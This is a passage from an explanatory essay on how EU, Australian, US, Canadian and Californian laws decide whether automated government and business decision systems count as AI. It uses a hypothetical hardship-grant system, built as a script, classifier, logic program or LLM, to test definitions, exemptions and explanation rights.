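A reasonable compromise is to decide whether a system needs oversight by its effect on people, and how to oversee it by the kind of system it is. Recent Australian proposals partly do the first. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) defines automated decision-making as using automated technology to make decisions or help people make them, whatever the technique. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework in September 2026, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. The government plans its own framework, though iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists it among the government's AI safety priorities. A definition like Chaney's would cover the aged care tool whether or not it counts as AI, whereas some existing laws depend much more on that label.

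Disclosure requirements need more detail than most proposals contain, because what a reviewer needs depends on the kind of system. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make "business rules and algorithms" available for independent expert scrutiny. For Robodebt, this would have shown experts the division by 26. For the Dutch model, it would have shown them the question about citizenship and the points for low incomes, but not necessarily the past decisions behind those points. For an LLM, the instructions alone would not be enough to rerun a decision. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions, which is more useful here because the auditor could ask for whatever the particular system requires.

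The compromise has a problem when a kind of system can't meet the standard at all. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* includes evidence from Castlepoint Systems, a company that uses what it calls explainable AI. Castlepoint told the inquiry that LLMs have no place in decisions where a mistake could harm someone, because people can't contest a decision that nobody can trace. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its argument deserves an answer. If the law entitles every refused applicant to the real reason, and an office can't reliably get it from an LLM, the office can't lawfully use an LLM for that decision. The technique then affects whether the system is acceptable, even though the law doesn't mention it.

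Setting that standard in law is better than banning a technique by name. An LLM could qualify later if researchers find a way to establish its reasons, and a rule-based tool that nobody outside the department can follow would fail today. Amnesty International instead wants to ban self-learning algorithms in public decisions that significantly affect people. In the Netherlands, such a ban would have removed the risk model and left the €3,000 threshold in place.

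## How does the law separate AI from ordinary software?

The EU's AI Act covers only "AI systems", apart from separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Its strictest duties apply to a list of sensitive uses, including deciding who gets public benefits. The Act would probably apply to a decision tree that the grant office trained on old cases, but almost certainly not to the same tree typed in by hand, even though both would give every applicant the same decision.

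### One deciding word

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The four-line script meets nearly all of them:

| Element | Meaning | Does the script meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | runs on hardware and software | yes |
| Autonomy | produces output with some independence from people | probably |
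| Adaptiveness | *may* keep learning once in use | no, but this is optional |
| Objectives | has stated or implied goals | yes, to pay those who qualify |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | no |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | yes, a decision |
| Influence | can affect a physical or virtual environment | yes, a payment |

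The Commission takes the definition's phrase "infers *how* to generate outputs" to refer to the way a system was built, so somebody must have used an AI technique to get from inputs to outputs. The script infers "pay" from an income of 1,450 and a rent of 720 in the everyday sense of the word, but that isn't enough to meet the definition.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, names two families of such techniques: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, points out that these statements seem to conflict, because people define the rules of an expert system too.

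The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, along with machine learning from spam filters to language models. They exclude four groups:

- **Basic data processing**, such as filtering a customer database.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula.
- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Robodebt's averaging would presumably have been outside the Act as well.
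- **Aids to established mathematical optimisation**, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation.

The guidelines' examples are hard to reconcile. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, then exclude a chess program that searches. They also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems that count as AI. Data Protection Report, commenting on the draft, concluded that the definition seems to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, regardless of who wrote them. The final version of July 2025 kept the passages that this commentary criticised. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

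### Is logistic regression AI?

The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This exclusion could decide whether the Act covers the office's logistic classifier. Lenders and insurers often use regression to score customers, so Data Protection Report expected the exclusion to exempt many systems that would otherwise be subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

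The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the sentence is only about optimisation. A later paragraph of the guidelines distinguishes between making a system compute more efficiently, which is outside the definition, and adjusting its decision-making model. An office that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a benefit is doing the second. ICCL adds that, under Recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. One of the Commission's reasons for excluding a method is that people have used it for many years, which ICCL calls "bizarre".

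ICCL has the better argument about the grant. The guidelines describe supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled examples, which is what the office did with its caseworkers' past decisions. The guidelines' examples of simple prediction are mostly plain averages, while the classifier weighs three facts about each applicant. Still, an operator who wants to avoid the Act can quote an official sentence to support its case.

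### Classifying the hardship grant

| Version | AI system? | How certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-line script | no | fairly certain, if people wrote the rule |
| Smart contract with the same rule | no | fairly certain; running on a blockchain makes no difference |
| Logistic classifier | probably | doubtful, because of the sentence on regression |
| LLM that reads the letter and decides | yes | certain |

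A small change in programming style makes even the script doubtful. An official could write the policy as a logic program, as Sergot and colleagues did with the British Nationality Act:

```
eligible(X) :- income(X, I), I < 1500, has_child(X).
eligible(X) :- income(X, I), I < 1500, rent(X, R), R > 700.
```

These lines state when an applicant X is eligible, and a general-purpose inference engine works out whether the conditions hold. The guidelines list "inference and deductive engines" among AI techniques, so on a literal reading this program is an AI system but the script isn't. A sensible regulator would probably treat them alike, since both express the same policy and were written by the same official.

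EU legislators clearly expect some rule-based systems to count as AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, includes a code for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI types. It also keeps a separate data rule for high-risk systems developed without training a model.

The hybrid in the office's longer description, where an LLM reads the letter and a script decides, is harder to classify. The LLM is certainly AI, but the Act exempts some AI from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, and the office could argue that its LLM does only this. The argument is convincing for "my rent is 720" but much less so for the father whose son stays at weekends, because the LLM's choice between "child: yes" and "child: no" can settle his case.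 The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people.

### Rules that an AI wrote

If the office pastes its policy into an LLM and gets exactly the four-line script a programmer would have typed, did people alone define the rules?

If what matters is who wrote the code, people alone did not define the rules. Under Recital 12, inference includes the capability to derive "models or algorithms" from inputs, and the LLM derived an algorithm from a sentence of policy. But programmers now routinely have LLMs write their code, so under this reading much ordinary software would count as an AI system. Most of it would face no duties under the Act, but benefits software would.

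The office could reply that the LLM was merely a tool and that the finished script can't infer anything. But the second argument would also rule out a trained decision tree, which can't learn anything new after training. The guidelines still treat trained models as AI because of how they were built.

A better test is whether the LLM settled anything that people had left open. Officials chose the limits of 1,500 and 700 and the exception for parents, so a faithful translation into code is still their rule. But their policy doesn't say when a child who stays at weekends counts. Suppose the LLM added `nights_per_week >= 4` to fill that gap. If a programmer deployed the code after a quick look, no person defined that condition, but an official who considered the line and adopted it would arguably have defined it.

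The guidelines don't address this question. An office that relies on the exclusion should keep its prompt, the LLM's draft and a record of who approved each change, because the final code can be identical in all these cases. This matters for products like Aethis's, where an LLM drafts the rules.

### What an operator gains from each label

If the grant system is high-risk AI, its provider must manage its risks, document it, log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. The office must assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it uses the system. None of these duties binds the office yet. The European Union's amending regulation left Article 3(1) unchanged but postponed the duties for benefits and similar uses to 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change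 brings it forward.

The provider first decides which category its system belongs to. A provider that considers its AI system exempt from the high-risk duties must still enter it in a public database, but one that considers its system ordinary software has nothing to register. Since July 2026, the database entry no longer has to summarise the grounds for the exemption. Equality bodies and similar authorities can request information and documents that exist under the Act, but an office that never treated its software as AI would have had no reason to create them.

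A company can therefore profit from telling investors that its product is AI and telling regulators that it is established statistics. It may be able to defend both statements, because "AI" has no fixed meaning in a sales brochure. An outsider who finds a brochure that calls the product AI should send it to the regulator. The brochure won't prove how the system works, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask for the training records.

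Data protection law could soon give companies the opposite incentive. The EU is negotiating the rest of its "digital omnibus", a second package of changes that would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among other laws. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the member states' version contains an Article 88bis, which would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. Max Schrems, chairman of the privacy group noyb, complains in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that processing which is illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent. Schrems is a committed opponent of the change, and people would still have a right to object to the processing. But if the article passes in this form, a company could want its software to count as AI under one law and not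 under the other.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves operators to classify their own systems. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion,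 or using it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit, but that isn't the rate of compliance, because some of the 391 may have used no such tool and others may have used one in a way the law permits without an audit. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from those that broke the law. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement provided stronger evidence of a problem. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the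 comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Weak enforcement may explain much of that difference, but self-classification makes enforcement harder, because an official who sees no audit on a website must first find out how the employer uses its tool.

### A law that names smart contracts

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates some smart contracts by name. Its Article 36 covers people who sell or deploy them to carry out data-sharing agreements. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements: robust access controls, archives of transactions and code, a safe way to stop the contract, and consistency with the underlying agreement.

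The grant contract pays out money and doesn't execute a data-sharing agreement, so Article 36 doesn't apply to it. If it did, a version with neither a pause function nor an upgrade key would fail the article's requirements, because nobody could stop it. Outsiders could see from the bytecode that both were missing, whereas they can't tell from a classifier's answers whether it "infers". They would still need the data-sharing agreement to check that the contract matches it.

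The second omnibus package would remove this requirement, which Frankfurt School (2026) supports because it considers the provision impracticable. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* instead describes the proposal as replacing the obligation with compliance through harmonised standards. Article 36 stays in force while negotiations continue.

### Laws that start from the decision

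Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies whether a script, a classifier or an LLM did the processing. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. For a public grant office, the most important exception is for automated decisions authorised by a law that also protects the people affected.

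Operators can try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations. In the *SCHUFA* case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency Schufa how it had calculated her score. Schufa argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and Schufa would have no duty to.

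The same reasoning could cover a score that one department sends to another. If a contractor's classifier rated grant applicants and the office refused nearly everyone with a low rating, the contractor couldn't avoid Article 22 by arguing that an official signs the refusal letters.

In February 2025 the court ruled that a person refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract, which cost €10 a month, based on an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

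For the grant classifier, an explanation such as "we would have paid you if your income had been 1,479" might therefore meet the court's test. But a letter telling the foreign national that he would have got the grant with a rent of 801 should fail it, because the office also used his nationality in the decision and the letter left that out.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold explanations. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. So a vendor with a secret formula, as in the COMPAS dispute, could not simply refuse to explain an automated decision in the EU.

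The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to drop the planned changes to Article 22's structure. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that Parliament's draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier parliamentary draft. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 and both rulings still apply.

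Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2020, is broader than Article 22 because it also covers systems that only assist an official's judgement. It names rule-based systems and regression alongside neural networks. Departments must publish an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. All four versions of the grant would need an assessment if a Canadian federal department ran them.

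In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow by 1 January 2027. The rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing and employment. Even a spreadsheet can count if used that way. The rules wouldn't cover a public grant office, but they could cover a private lender using the same four-line script.

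These laws avoid the argument about what "infers" means, but most of them depend on another internal fact, the role people play in the decision. A caseworker who approves every recommendation could make an automated decision look human, as the reviewer at Revenue NSW did. California's rules count a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An investigator can test part of this from records, such as how often reviewers overruled the system and how long they spent on each file.
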